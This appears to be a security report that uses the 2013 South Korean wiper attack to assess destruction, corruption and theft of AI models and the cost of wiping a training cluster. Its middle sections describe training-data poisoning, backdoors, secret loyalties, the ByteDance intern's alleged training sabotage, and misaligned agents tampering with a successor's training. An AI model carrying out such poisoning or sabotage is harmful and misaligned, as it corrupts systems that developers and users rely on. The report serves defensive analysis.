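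Because a remote-access trojan can add components, its operator can copy files for months and then install a wiper without breaking in again. The March attackers had tools for both spying and wiping by the end of January. According to SecurityWeek, McAfee warned that an adversary could gather intelligence from military networks and then suddenly wipe them.

A company that discovers such a trojan therefore cannot assume that theft is the worst that could happen. Blocking large transfers out of its network may stop the intruder from stealing data, but the intruder can still use the trojan to erase the computers. The intruder would then lose its own access to those machines.

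### Attribution to North Korea

South Korea's investigators relied mainly on signs that the attackers had reused old tools and infrastructure. According to Martin, a KISA spokesman announced in April 2013 that North Korean hackers had been using 22 of the internet addresses from the attack since 2009. The spokesman also linked 18 of the 76 identified pieces of malware to earlier North Korean attacks. Many of the addresses belonged to anonymous relays or hijacked machines, but Martin reports that a few led directly to North Korea. Investigators also pointed to eight months of preparation, which roughly fits the first intrusions in June 2012. Such long preparation suggests that the group was well supported, but it doesn't show which country supported it.

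The reported figures differ, partly because the investigation was still under way. ZATAZ lists 14 malware variants as of 25 March, far fewer than the April total. It also cites the Korea Communications Commission's figure of 47,800 damaged machines, while KISA gives 48,700. The two numbers differ only in the order of two digits, so one may be a copying error.

The reuse argument depends on earlier attributions being correct. If the hackers who used those 22 addresses in 2009 were not North Korean, the addresses do not implicate North Korea in 2013. Investigators used the same reasoning for the June attack, pointing to an address that matched one from previous cases, according to Global Voices' *South Korea Suspects North Korea Was Behind June Hacking Attack* (2013). The addresses that led directly to North Korea would not depend on earlier attributions, but outsiders cannot check the network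 records behind them.

*Four Years of DarkSeoul Cyberattacks Against South Korea Continue on Anniversary* (2013), by the American security company Symantec, attributes the March wiping, attacks on financial companies in May and one of the floods on 25 June to a single gang. Symantec's technical director, Eric Chien, told SecurityWeek that similar methods had not been enough to connect the attacks definitively. The June malware changed his mind because it contained code that Symantec had seen only in the previous attacks. Symantec left open whether the gang worked for North Korea. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Chien estimated that the gang had between 10 and 50 members but could not identify them.

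#### The two hacktivist groups

Two unknown groups claimed responsibility for the March attack, presenting themselves as hackers with a political cause. The "Whois" group left pictures of skulls on several victims' computers and defaced websites, including LG Uplus's. The "NewRomanic Cyber Army Team" put a message on victims' websites a day after the attack. The group claimed to have destroyed more than 180,000 PCs, nearly four times KISA's count, and to hold millions of personal records. It also gave login details for an online storage account, but the account soon went offline, and Martin found it unclear whether it had ever contained stolen data.

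Martin concludes that the groups were probably invented to give the real attackers deniability and waste investigators' time. Neither had any known history or claimed another attack afterwards. They also did not name a grievance, although hacktivists normally want people to know what they are protesting against. McAfee concluded that a single group was probably behind both names, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers behind Dark Seoul are back*.

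Some of the evidence connecting these groups to the wiper is weaker than it looks. The NewRomanic message used the words *Hastati* and *Principes*, which resemble the text in the wipers. But Blasco noted on 20 March that other companies had already published information about the wiper, so an impostor might have been able to copy them. DShield wanted the Whois defacements treated as a separate story. ZATAZ found that the malware used against LG Uplus also wiped the boot record, which makes a connection more plausible but does not prove that the same people were responsible.

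#### Denials and doubts

North Korea has denied responsibility for attacks on South Korean banks and government networks and says it has been a victim too. Weeks before the March attack, it accused South Korea and the United States of causing an internet outage that lasted several days. We can learn little from the denial, because North Korea would probably have issued it whether or not it was guilty.

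Doubts from security companies deserve more attention, but they vary in quality. Malwarebytes' *Who is ‘Whois’ ?* (2013) noted on 26 March that no evidence had emerged against North Korea, which was reasonable two weeks before KISA announced its findings. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 went further. It wrote after the 2015 discoveries that investigators had first suspected North Korea because of a Chinese internet address, and that no other strong evidence had appeared since. The address turned out to belong to Nonghyup, so it was worthless as evidence. Unit 42 may also have thought the 22 reused addresses and 18 reused programs were weak evidence, but it did not discuss them.

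Later researchers have generally been more confident. *Since the hacking of Sony Pictures*, a paper for the security conference VB2018, attributes the March attack to Andariel, which it describes as a branch of the Lazarus Group. The paper also blames Lazarus for the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. According to the paper, Andariel mainly steals confidential data from South Korea's military and defence industry. That fits McAfee's account of a group that could use its access for either theft or destruction.

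## Destruction, corruption and theft of an AI model told apart

The 2013 attackers had tools for both spying and wiping. An intruder in a training cluster could also alter the model and leave it in place. Destruction, corruption and theft are easiest to tell apart by what the owner has afterwards. Destruction leaves the owner with nothing usable, corruption leaves a model that still runs but is wrong, and theft leaves the owner's model intact but gives someone else a copy. They are losses of availability, integrity and confidentiality, respectively.

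Suppose a model has only three weights: 1.47, −0.20 and 0.85. If an attacker overwrites them with zeros and no other copy exists, the owner has to train the model again. If the attacker only removes the minus sign, the file still loads, but some of the model's answers change. If the attacker copies the file, the owner's model works as before.

| | Destruction | Corruption | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
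| What the owner notices | Files or machines stop working, usually at once | Perhaps nothing, or poor results with no obvious cause | Perhaps nothing, unless someone spots the transfer |
| Whether the owner can undo it | Yes, if a good copy survives | Yes, if a copy survives from before the tampering | No |
| How fast it works | Within minutes | From a single edit to months of interference | As fast as the thief can copy a very large file |
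| Access the attacker needs | Permission to overwrite or delete, including on backups | Permission to change weights, data or code, but none to poison public training data | Permission to read, and a route out |
| Who gains | Anyone who benefits from the owner's delay | Rivals, or whoever controls the hidden behaviour | The thief, and anyone the thief supplies |

Corruption can be harder to undo than destruction, because the operator has to work out when it began. For example, an operator might save a checkpoint at the end of each day and keep the last seven. If a wiper strikes on day 30 but misses the checkpoints, the operator loses at most a day of training, plus the time for repairs. If someone starts tampering on day 12 and nobody notices until day 30, the operator has already deleted the last clean checkpoint, from day 11.

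Nobody can reverse the theft of a model's weights. A company can change a stolen password in minutes, but replacing stolen weights would mean training a different model, and the thief could keep using the old one.

The difference in who gains matters for relations between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a scenario called "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries slow AI development by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups, but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage their rivals. A developer might meet both conditions with defences that stop weak attackers but not strong ones, so the scenario doesn't show that a developer can block theft while remaining open to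 destruction.

### Model sabotage and model subversion

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide corruption into two kinds. Model sabotage degrades a model, for example by making it less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes a model behave in ways that serve the attacker, and may leave its ordinary performance unchanged.

Subversion ranges from crude to very subtle. Testers can find a consistent political slant by asking the model enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase or signs that it is working on US government code. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and would work towards the attacker's goals in many situations. Banerjee and Aarne judge that models do not yet have the abilities a secret loyalty would require, but may gain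 them soon.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route to both sabotage and subversion. Developers collect much of their data from the public internet, so an attacker may not have to enter the company's network. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. They also cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

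Outsiders can poison public data, but they cannot control whether the poisoned data gets past the developer's filters. Insiders can study the filters first, and can reach the private data that developers use later in training. A wiper cannot be delivered through public data, because someone has to get it running on the owner's machines.

Wiping leaves no model to perform badly or to serve the attacker, so it is neither model sabotage nor model subversion. Banerjee and Aarne class outages as an availability problem, which they set aside because they think market incentives already address it. They also exclude bugs that an attacker plants in training infrastructure to slow development, though they call such attacks "quite plausible". Their scheme therefore leaves out two direct ways to delay a rival's training run, erasing the cluster and slowing it down.

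The word "sabotage" needs care because its meaning varies between sources. Barnett and Scher use it for any substantial interference with a rival's AI development, which would include wiping a cluster. Banerjee and Aarne write that sabotage is relatively easy to detect, but they are referring to sabotage that makes a finished model worse, which benchmarks will show.

### Hard cases

Malware that encrypts every checkpoint and demands a ransom is destructive if its makers never kept a key, because paying cannot bring the data back. The victim may also lose days negotiating. With ordinary ransomware, the loss becomes permanent only if the attacker never supplies a working key. The victim usually can't tell on the first day which kind it has, so it makes sense to begin recovery as if no key existed.

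An attacker could also destroy the owner's encryption keys and leave the encrypted weights untouched. If no copy of the keys exists elsewhere, this counts as destruction, because the owner can no longer use the model. It would also be quick, since a typical key is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a large model may fill terabytes. Technicians can sometimes rebuild a wiped boot record, but nobody can work out a lost key if the encryption is strong. Developers who encrypt weights to prevent theft therefore also have to protect the keys against loss.

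If an intruder steals the weights and then wipes the original, a definition based only on what the owner has left would count the destruction but miss the theft. The two harms should be recorded separately because they need different responses. Restoring a backup repairs the destruction, but the thief still has a copy. The wiping may also erase the logs that would have revealed the copying. The 2013 attack left similar uncertainty about what the intruders had copied beforehand.

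An administrator who deletes the wrong storage volume by mistake destroys data just as a wiper would, but this is not an attack because the administrator did not intend the harm. An accident is usually easier to recover from, since the administrator does not also seek out and delete the backups.

Intent is harder to judge when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes the data. The deletion was an accident if the agent misunderstood its instructions, but an attack through the agent if an outsider planted text that tricked it into deleting files. The agent might also have acted on goals of its own. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents among the possible attackers, mainly because such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor. The owner can start restoring data before knowing which of these happened, but should find out before giving the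 agent its access back.

Slow interference is the hardest case to classify. If an attacker makes every machine in a cluster run at 90% of its normal speed, a 90-day training run takes 100 days. The weights are correct and nothing needs rebuilding, so this is a partial loss of availability without destruction. If the attacker interferes with the calculations instead, the run may finish on time but produce a bad model, which is corruption. In both cases the owner permanently loses computing time and may blame faulty hardware or a bug.

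### The ByteDance intern affair

In August 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). This is the best-documented case of an insider disrupting model training.

ByteDance said the interference had not affected its online operations or other commercial projects. It said online claims of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated, TechNode (2024) reported. The company then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (1.1 million US dollars), according to Insurance Journal (2024). It also demanded a public apology, a second TechNode (2024) article reported.

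The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Tian gave his version on a podcast and five named people who had worked on or alongside the projects published theirs. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), compares these accounts with ByteDance's notices from 2024.

| | ByteDance | Tian | The five colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
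| Method | Writing and altering code to attack training tasks | A program that stopped or froze tasks, used about five times | Altered weights and training software, and randomly stopped processes |
| Work affected | A research project | One other intern's experiments | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Motive | Unhappiness with how the team shared its resources | Anger at an intern who was stopping other people's tasks | A shortage of computing power for his own project |

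The colleagues say the trouble began with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. The project relied on a ready-made language model to process text, and they accuse Tian of mixing random noise into that model's weights. LlamaGen's lead author fixed the problem by downloading a fresh copy of the model, but nobody found the cause at the time.

Goku, a larger video-generation project, became the main target between May and July. According to the colleagues, training at first broke down every day or two, and later could hardly run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Tian attended the meetings about the faults, so he could hear what the team suspected.

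Some of the alleged changes would have corrupted the training itself. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the colleagues say Tian altered the optimizer so that corrections increased the model's error. In the earlier example, a correction of 0.03 would raise the weight from 1.50 to 1.53 instead of lowering it to 1.47. They also accuse him of doubling the size of the corrections while the logs showed normal values, and of making the order of the training data impossible to reproduce.

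The team found suspicious code in one machine's training software on 30 July. Only the owner and Tian had logged in to that machine, and Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found files in Tian's personal directory that appeared to be tools for disrupting training.

ByteDance's version is the safest to rely on, since it follows an internal investigation and the company had reason to play the affair down. The colleagues gave a longer, detailed account under their own names. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), checked three of the witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. That supports their claim to have been there, but does not prove what Tian did. The colleagues also wanted to warn investors about Tian, who had not publicly answered their new allegations by mid-October.

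Tian says he wanted to free computing power for others. Stopping a task could do that, but 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) points out that the methods the colleagues describe would have wasted computing time without freeing any. His explanation is therefore plausible only if his account of the method is right.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 dollars at the rate used for the original claim) for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, 凤凰网 reports. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw the ruling and said he also had to forfeit his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it may include the forfeited wages. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026. Because Tian admits breaking the company's rules, the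 finding of breach does not show which account of his methods is true.

Tian says he briefly reduced the availability of a colleague's experiments, while his colleagues say he both interrupted and corrupted training. Nobody accuses him of stealing or erasing a model.

If the colleagues are right, the case also qualifies Banerjee and Aarne's view that model sabotage is fairly easy to detect. The Goku team could see that training was going badly, but took months to discover that a person was causing it. Banerjee and Aarne also expect developers to notice noise in a model's weights, because they can compare the model's error with that of earlier checkpoints. That check may not have helped the LlamaGen team, because the noise was in a component they had downloaded rather than trained.

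The colleagues also say that Tian's tools used administrator rights to replace software on the training machines, according to 钛媒体. Someone with those rights can normally delete files too. The 2013 attackers had to take over patch management servers to get similar control of their victims' PCs, but Tian, as an intern at ByteDance, may already have had enough access to erase some of the machines his colleagues were using.

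## What a wiping attack would cost a training run

Anyone with administrator rights over a training cluster could, in principle, erase its machines within minutes. The owner's loss would depend on which assets had copies the attacker could not reach and how long it took to restore everything.

### What the owner would have to replace

| Asset | Where copies usually are | How the owner replaces it |
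|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | The cluster's storage, other machines' memory and disks, sometimes an outside cloud service | Load the newest good copy and repeat the training done since |
| Training data | The cluster's object storage, and partly the original sources | Copy it back, or collect and clean it again |
| Code and configuration | Code repositories, engineers' computers and management systems | Restore the last trusted version |
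| Node software | Installation images in the management zone | Reinstall every node from a clean image |
| Firmware | Chips on motherboards, accelerators, network cards and drives, with originals at the manufacturers | Rewrite it remotely or by hand, or replace the part |
| Hardware | A small pool of spare machines | Repair it or buy more |

Checkpoints usually have more copies than anything else in the cluster. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes saving one about every 250 training steps. The developers deleted most older checkpoints to free up space, but usually kept one from every 5,000 steps. A scheduled job also copied finished checkpoints to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service outside the cluster. The initial training of the largest model took 450,000 steps, so if the developers had needed to fall back to the latest of the 5,000-step checkpoints,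 they would have lost at most about 1% of that work.

Small teams can do something similar. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model trained on one rented eight-GPU machine. A separate computer fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours and kept a copy only after a second pass found nothing left to transfer.

Training code changes throughout a run, so an old copy may be a poor substitute. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 restarts in three months to change code or data. ByteDance's engineers also kept tuning the code during two large runs. By the end, it used the hardware 25% more efficiently than at the start in the first run and 58% more efficiently in the second. If an attack had left only the original code for the second run, each remaining day of training would have taken about 1.6 days.

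Configuration is easier to overlook. Engineers may have the training code on their laptops, but probably not the settings of every network switch or the list of who is allowed to use which machines.

### How clusters survive ordinary faults

Large clusters break down so often that their operators have had to automate recovery. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives figures from a run on about 16,000 GPUs at Meta. Training stopped 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours on average, and 419 of these interruptions were unexpected. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest.

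The basic recovery method combines checkpoints with spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 nodes with four in reserve. A single failed GPU stopped the whole job, so the developers replaced the broken node with a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

Restarting every machine after each failure becomes very wasteful as a cluster grows. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at Meta has a failure about every 18 minutes. Restarting all the machines takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes for training, and some of that time goes to repeating lost work. Meta's system normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds. A failure therefore destroys up to 33 minutes of work, or 16.7 minutes on average, as *PHOENIX* (2026) calculates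 from these figures.

Meta's solution was to divide the cluster into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If a machine fails, only its group has to restart while the other 11 continue. The repaired group copies the current state from a healthy one, so it does not need the last saved checkpoint. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, losing a group and bringing it back stopped the whole cluster for about three minutes in total.

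Google used a similar approach for *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour, but the system continued training with fewer chips and lost only tens of seconds each time. It also used partial replay, immediately repeating any step with suspicious results to check whether a chip had miscalculated. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed a hardware error.

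| Run | Accelerators | Share of time spent training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | About 16,000 | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | 93.4% | *Gemini 2.5* |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, restarting everything | About 100,000 | 44% (estimate) | Salpekar and colleagues |
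| Meta, restarting one group | About 100,000 | 80% (estimate) | Salpekar and colleagues |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Google's counts all the time its chips spent computing, including the about 4.5% of steps that were repeats or rollbacks for debugging. The size of the run also matters. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97% on a similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

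In all these runs, a typical hardware fault cost minutes of training rather than days, and the operators could plan for it.

### Why these protections do not cover an attacker

Operators choose how many spare machines to keep by estimating how many will fail at once. ByteDance assumes that machines fail independently, because its engineers found simultaneous failures "extremely rare". It keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which meant four spares for a job on 1,024 machines.

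To see why so few are enough, suppose that a cluster has 1,000 machines and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one machine fails per day. If failures are independent, the chance of more than four on the same day is only about 0.4%, and the chance of all 1,000 is 1 in 10<sup>3000</sup>.

An attacker who controls the management plane can make all 1,000 fail together, so the calculation no longer applies. The worst case in ByteDance's restart tests was a broken network switch that took out 32 machines. Research on fault tolerance usually deals with this kind of breakdown. *FailBench* (2026), for example, compares eight ways of recovering from crashes under planned schedules of faults.

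The location of the checkpoints creates the same problem. ByteDance's system copies them to the memory and disks of other machines in the cluster, choosing machines that are unlikely to be removed from the job together. This makes recovery from a single fault very fast. But memory loses its contents when a machine loses power, and a wiper could overwrite all the disks at once.

Meta also writes checkpoints to remote storage so it can restart the whole system. Those checkpoints would survive the loss of every GPU server, but the training machines need permission to write to the storage during the run. Checkpoint software commonly also needs permission to delete old copies. An attacker who took over an account with both permissions could erase the remote checkpoints too.

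The attacker could also prepare by quietly stopping the job that sends copies outside the cluster. Training would continue normally while the newest outside copy grew older. The 2013 intruders spent nine months inside their victims' networks, which would be ample time for this.

### The cost formula

The time lost to a wiping attack has four parts:

time lost = age of the newest surviving checkpoint + rebuilding + restoring data + checking that nothing was altered

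Multiplying the result by the number of accelerators and their hourly price gives the cost of the computing time. If two of the tasks overlap, the operator should count the shared time only once.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators that each cost $2 an hour. The cluster then costs $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day, and an ordinary fault that wastes 15 minutes costs $50,000. Fifteen minutes is close to the average time spent repeating work calculated in *PHOENIX*, although Meta's newer method loses much less.

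Suppose that a wiper destroys every online checkpoint and the newest offline copy is 7 days old. Rebuilding takes 10 days, including restoring and checking the data. The total loss is 17 days, or 408 hours, which costs $81.6 million, as much as 1,632 ordinary faults.

The next table varies these assumptions. All its figures are invented except the 23 days for restoring data, which follow from an assumed transfer speed, explained below.

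| Event | Age of surviving checkpoint | Rebuilding | Further time for restoring data | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper, offline copy from yesterday | 1 day | 10 days | None | 11 days | $52.8 million |
| Wiper, offline copy from last week | 7 days | 10 days | None | 17 days | $81.6 million |
| The same, but data restoration starts only after rebuilding | 7 days | 10 days | 23 days | 40 days | $192 million |
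| Wiper on day 60, no surviving copy | 60 days | 10 days | None | 70 days | $336 million |

Making an offline copy every day instead of every week could save up to $28.8 million in this example. But even if the copy were completely up to date when the attack hit, the 10 days of rebuilding would still cost $48 million.

The $2 price is an assumption, and some customers pay more. *Agaram 2.5B* reports paying about $32 an hour for eight H100 GPUs, or $4 each. At that price, the 17-day loss would cost $163.2 million. A company that owns its cluster pays no rent, but it still loses weeks of use from chips it has already bought.

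The formula could overstate the loss because it treats the cluster as either fully working or completely idle, when an operator could probably restart part of it early. But it also leaves out staff, replacement parts and the commercial cost of releasing a model late.

### Rebuilding the machines

Reinstalling software on thousands of machines can be quick if the management plane works. In a test on 1,024 machines at ByteDance, stopping a job, reassigning all its machines and setting up its software again took 768 seconds (about 13 minutes). The test did not include reinstalling the operating systems, but the same kind of automation can do that too.

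After an attack, the operator cannot trust this automation. The attacker may have erased the installation images or added malware to them, and may still have working passwords. Staff would first have to rebuild the management systems from a clean source and replace the logins. They would also need to find out how the attacker got in, or the rebuilt cluster could suffer the same attack. The assumed 10 days are mainly for this work and are close to the nine days that full recovery may have taken in South Korea in 2013, although a training cluster is a very different system.

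Damage to firmware could take much longer to repair. Guo and Tomlinson list components whose firmware an attacker might target, including BMCs, network cards, GPUs and storage controllers. Malicious code in this firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so a cluster may still be infected after its operator reinstalls every node.

An attacker could instead corrupt the firmware so that the part stops working. This can also happen by accident. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that switched some of Meta's solid-state drives to a read-only mode with serious errors. Meta's software found the affected servers and removed them from the job, which was possible because most of the others still worked. If every server had the same damage, there would be no working servers to replace them.

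If the BMC's firmware is damaged, administrators can't use it for remote repairs, and a technician may have to connect equipment to the motherboard or replace the board. If the 100,000 accelerators are in 12,500 servers and 50 technicians can each repair 20 servers a day, the repairs would take 12.5 days. If nobody could use the cluster during that time, the idle accelerators would cost $60 million.

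This assumes the technicians have all the parts they need. A manufacturer is unlikely to have thousands of identical server boards ready to ship, and replacing destroyed accelerators could take longer still. A wiper that affects only disks would not cause this problem, so the operator needs to find out early whether the attacker also reached the firmware.

### Restoring the weights and the data

The weights are the easiest large asset to restore. A checkpoint for a model with one trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes, assuming 2 bytes per weight and another 12 for the optimizer state. The 12-byte figure is consistent with Wan and colleagues, who state that a common optimizer needs six times as much memory as the weights. Copying the checkpoint back at 10 gigabytes per second would take about 23 minutes.

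Training data can be far larger. At the same speed, 20 petabytes, more than 1,400 times as much as 14 terabytes, would take about 23 days. If the cluster had to stand idle throughout, the delay would cost about $111 million.

Restore time depends heavily on the speed of the connection. Meta's storage for Llama 3 held 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers and could sustain 2 terabytes per second. At that speed, restoring 20 petabytes would take less than three hours. But this was the live storage next to the GPUs, and a backup in another building or on tape would probably be much slower. The wiper might also have erased the storage servers needed to receive the data.

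The operator may not need to restore the raw web pages before restarting, because language models train on text that software has already cleaned and divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At an assumed 4 bytes per token, that is about 95 terabytes, which would take under three hours to restore at 10 gigabytes per second.

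Keeping an outside copy of the finished training text is therefore a cheap way to avoid a long delay. Images and video do not shrink as much as text, so a model that trains on them may need a much larger backup. The operator could still restore the data in the order the run will use it and start training before the last files arrive.

#### The South Korean data centre fire of 2025

A fire at the South Korean government's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 shows what can happen when an organisation decides that its storage is too large to back up. The fire began with a lithium-ion battery while contractors were moving old batteries from the server floor to the basement, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korea data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025).

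The fire affected 647 government systems. It destroyed 96 of them, and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Of the destroyed systems, 95 had backups, as TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports. The exception was G-Drive, an online storage service that held 858 terabytes of work files, with a limit of 30 gigabytes for each official.

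Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, reports that about 750,000 officials lost files, though other reports give lower figures. An interior ministry source said G-Drive had no backup "due to its large capacity".

This explanation is hard to accept on technical grounds. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* points out that 858 terabytes is not much for a data centre. At 10 gigabytes per second, a full copy would take about one day, and later copies would be faster because only new and changed files would need copying. Cost or poor planning seems a more likely reason than size.

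The owner of a training cluster could easily make the same decision. The 20 petabytes in the example are 23 times the size of G-Drive, and Meta's storage for Llama 3 could hold 280 times as much as G-Drive. Skipping backups may be sensible for data that is easy to download again, but it is much riskier for data that people wrote or labelled for the company, or for web pages that have since disappeared.

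The systems with backups also took a long time to return. Tom's Hardware reports that only 17.8% of services were back online by 4 October, eight days after the fire started. Most of the affected systems had not burned. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, only 4.3% of the centre's servers had a standby that could take over immediately. Other systems had copies of their data but no servers ready to run them. The recovery teams reportedly had trouble identifying which data they had lost, so a training company should keep a list of its data outside the cluster.

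A deliberate attack on the same systems could have left far fewer than 95 with a usable copy.

### Checking for altered files

An attacker who could erase the cluster could probably also have changed files first, so the operator has to check the surviving copies before spending millions of dollars on further training.

The usual way to check a restored file is to compute its hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with one recorded earlier. The computer can do this while it copies the data back, so the check need not add much time. The earlier hashes must have been stored where the attacker could not reach them, or the attacker could have replaced them too.

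Hashes cannot help if the attacker altered a checkpoint before the operator recorded its hash. The operator could then go back to an older, trusted checkpoint, repeat the training and compare the results. This works only if the same calculation always gives exactly the same answer. Google requires such repeatability for its training systems, while Meta has a mode that switches off some of the usual optimisations for testing single servers.

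If the last trusted checkpoint is 7 days older than the newest one, checking the newest by repeating all the training in between would take another 7 days, so the operator might as well continue from the older checkpoint. Repeating one hour from each of those days would take only 7 hours and cost $1.4 million. This would probably reveal tampering that went on throughout the week, but could easily miss a single change made outside those hours.

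Even accidental errors can take a long time to trace. In Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent data corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations that took between several hours and several days. In one case, the fault had changed 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights. Those weights stood out because they had jumped by more than 10 million, but an attacker could make much smaller changes.

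## Whether the 2013 attack is a sound precedent for training clusters

On the surface, a bank's office network and a training cluster have little in common. Anyone who treats the attack of 20 March 2013 as a precedent is arguing by analogy that the two are alike in the ways that let the attackers succeed. The argument has five premises:

1. Attackers still destroy data by taking over the systems that administrators use to manage computers.
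2. A training cluster has systems of this kind, and they can change every machine at once.
3. Stored or shared credentials let an intruder move from office computers to the cluster.
4. Once an intruder controls the management systems, simple malware is enough.
5. Recovery is slow.

If all five are true, an intruder could stop a training run for days or weeks with methods that attackers have already used elsewhere. The argument depends most on whether any management system can change every node. If none can, the intruder would have to break into thousands of servers one by one. Office credentials matter less, because an insider, or an intruder who got into the cluster directly, would not need them.

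*When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Pleasants, 2026) compares AI clusters with the Ukrainian power grid, where the Russian group Sandworm used the grid's own control software to cut the power in 2022. Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, suggests that an attacker could feed false readings to a cluster's scheduler so that it would assign more work to machines that were already overheating. That might work in a cluster that runs many small jobs, but in a large training run nearly all the accelerators are already at full load, so the scheduler has little work to move. The article gives no example of anyone doing this to a cluster.

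### Destructive attacks from 2011 to 2026

Attackers had already hit the bank Nonghyup in April 2011, two years before the wiper attack, by sending deletion commands to its systems through a contractor's laptop. South Korean prosecutors said the commands destroyed 273 of 587 servers. They blamed North Korea and said the attackers had watched the laptop for about seven months. In one way, this is a better precedent for a training cluster than the 2013 attack, because the attackers targeted the servers directly.

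In August 2012 the Shamoon wiper erased about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, a larger attack than most that followed. Oil production continued because it ran on systems that the company kept on a separate network.

NotPetya spread in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Its makers had broken into the program's vendor, and Fortinet wrongly believed the DarkSeoul attackers had broken into a software vendor too. NotPetya collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to spread by itself, so it reached many companies outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk. An AI developer could lose machines to such malware without being its target.

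The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers in December 2023. A Ukrainian security official said it had wiped thousands of virtual servers and PCs, and that the intruders had been in the network since at least May. A virtual server is a simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others, so anyone who controls the software that runs them can delete many at once. Kyivstar's central systems resembled a data centre much more than the office PCs at KBS did.

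#### Poland, December 2025

The attackers who hit Polish energy companies on 29 December 2025 used a method very similar to the one used in 2013. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

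At the heating plant, the attackers took over a domain controller, a server that manages accounts and settings on an organisation's Windows computers. They put a wiper in a shared folder and changed the central settings so that the plant's computers would run it with system rights. Security software stopped the wiper after it had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly different version, which also failed. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept producing electricity.

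CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reported in August that the attackers had also targeted a second heating plant that December. The investigation took more than three months and found a route that nobody had seen before, which involved a private connection over a mobile network.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of the group Berserk Bear, while the security company ESET (2026) attributed the attack to Sandworm with "medium confidence" because the wiper resembled Sandworm's earlier ones. Both groups have links to Russia, and the evidence about the method doesn't depend on which of them was responsible.

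#### Stryker and Kubernetes, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, without using their own wiper. Companies use Microsoft's Intune service to manage employees' laptops and phones, and it can wipe a device remotely, for example after a theft. According to The Record's *Stryker says malware was involved in recent cyberattack as production lines reopen*, the attackers used this function on more than 200,000 devices.

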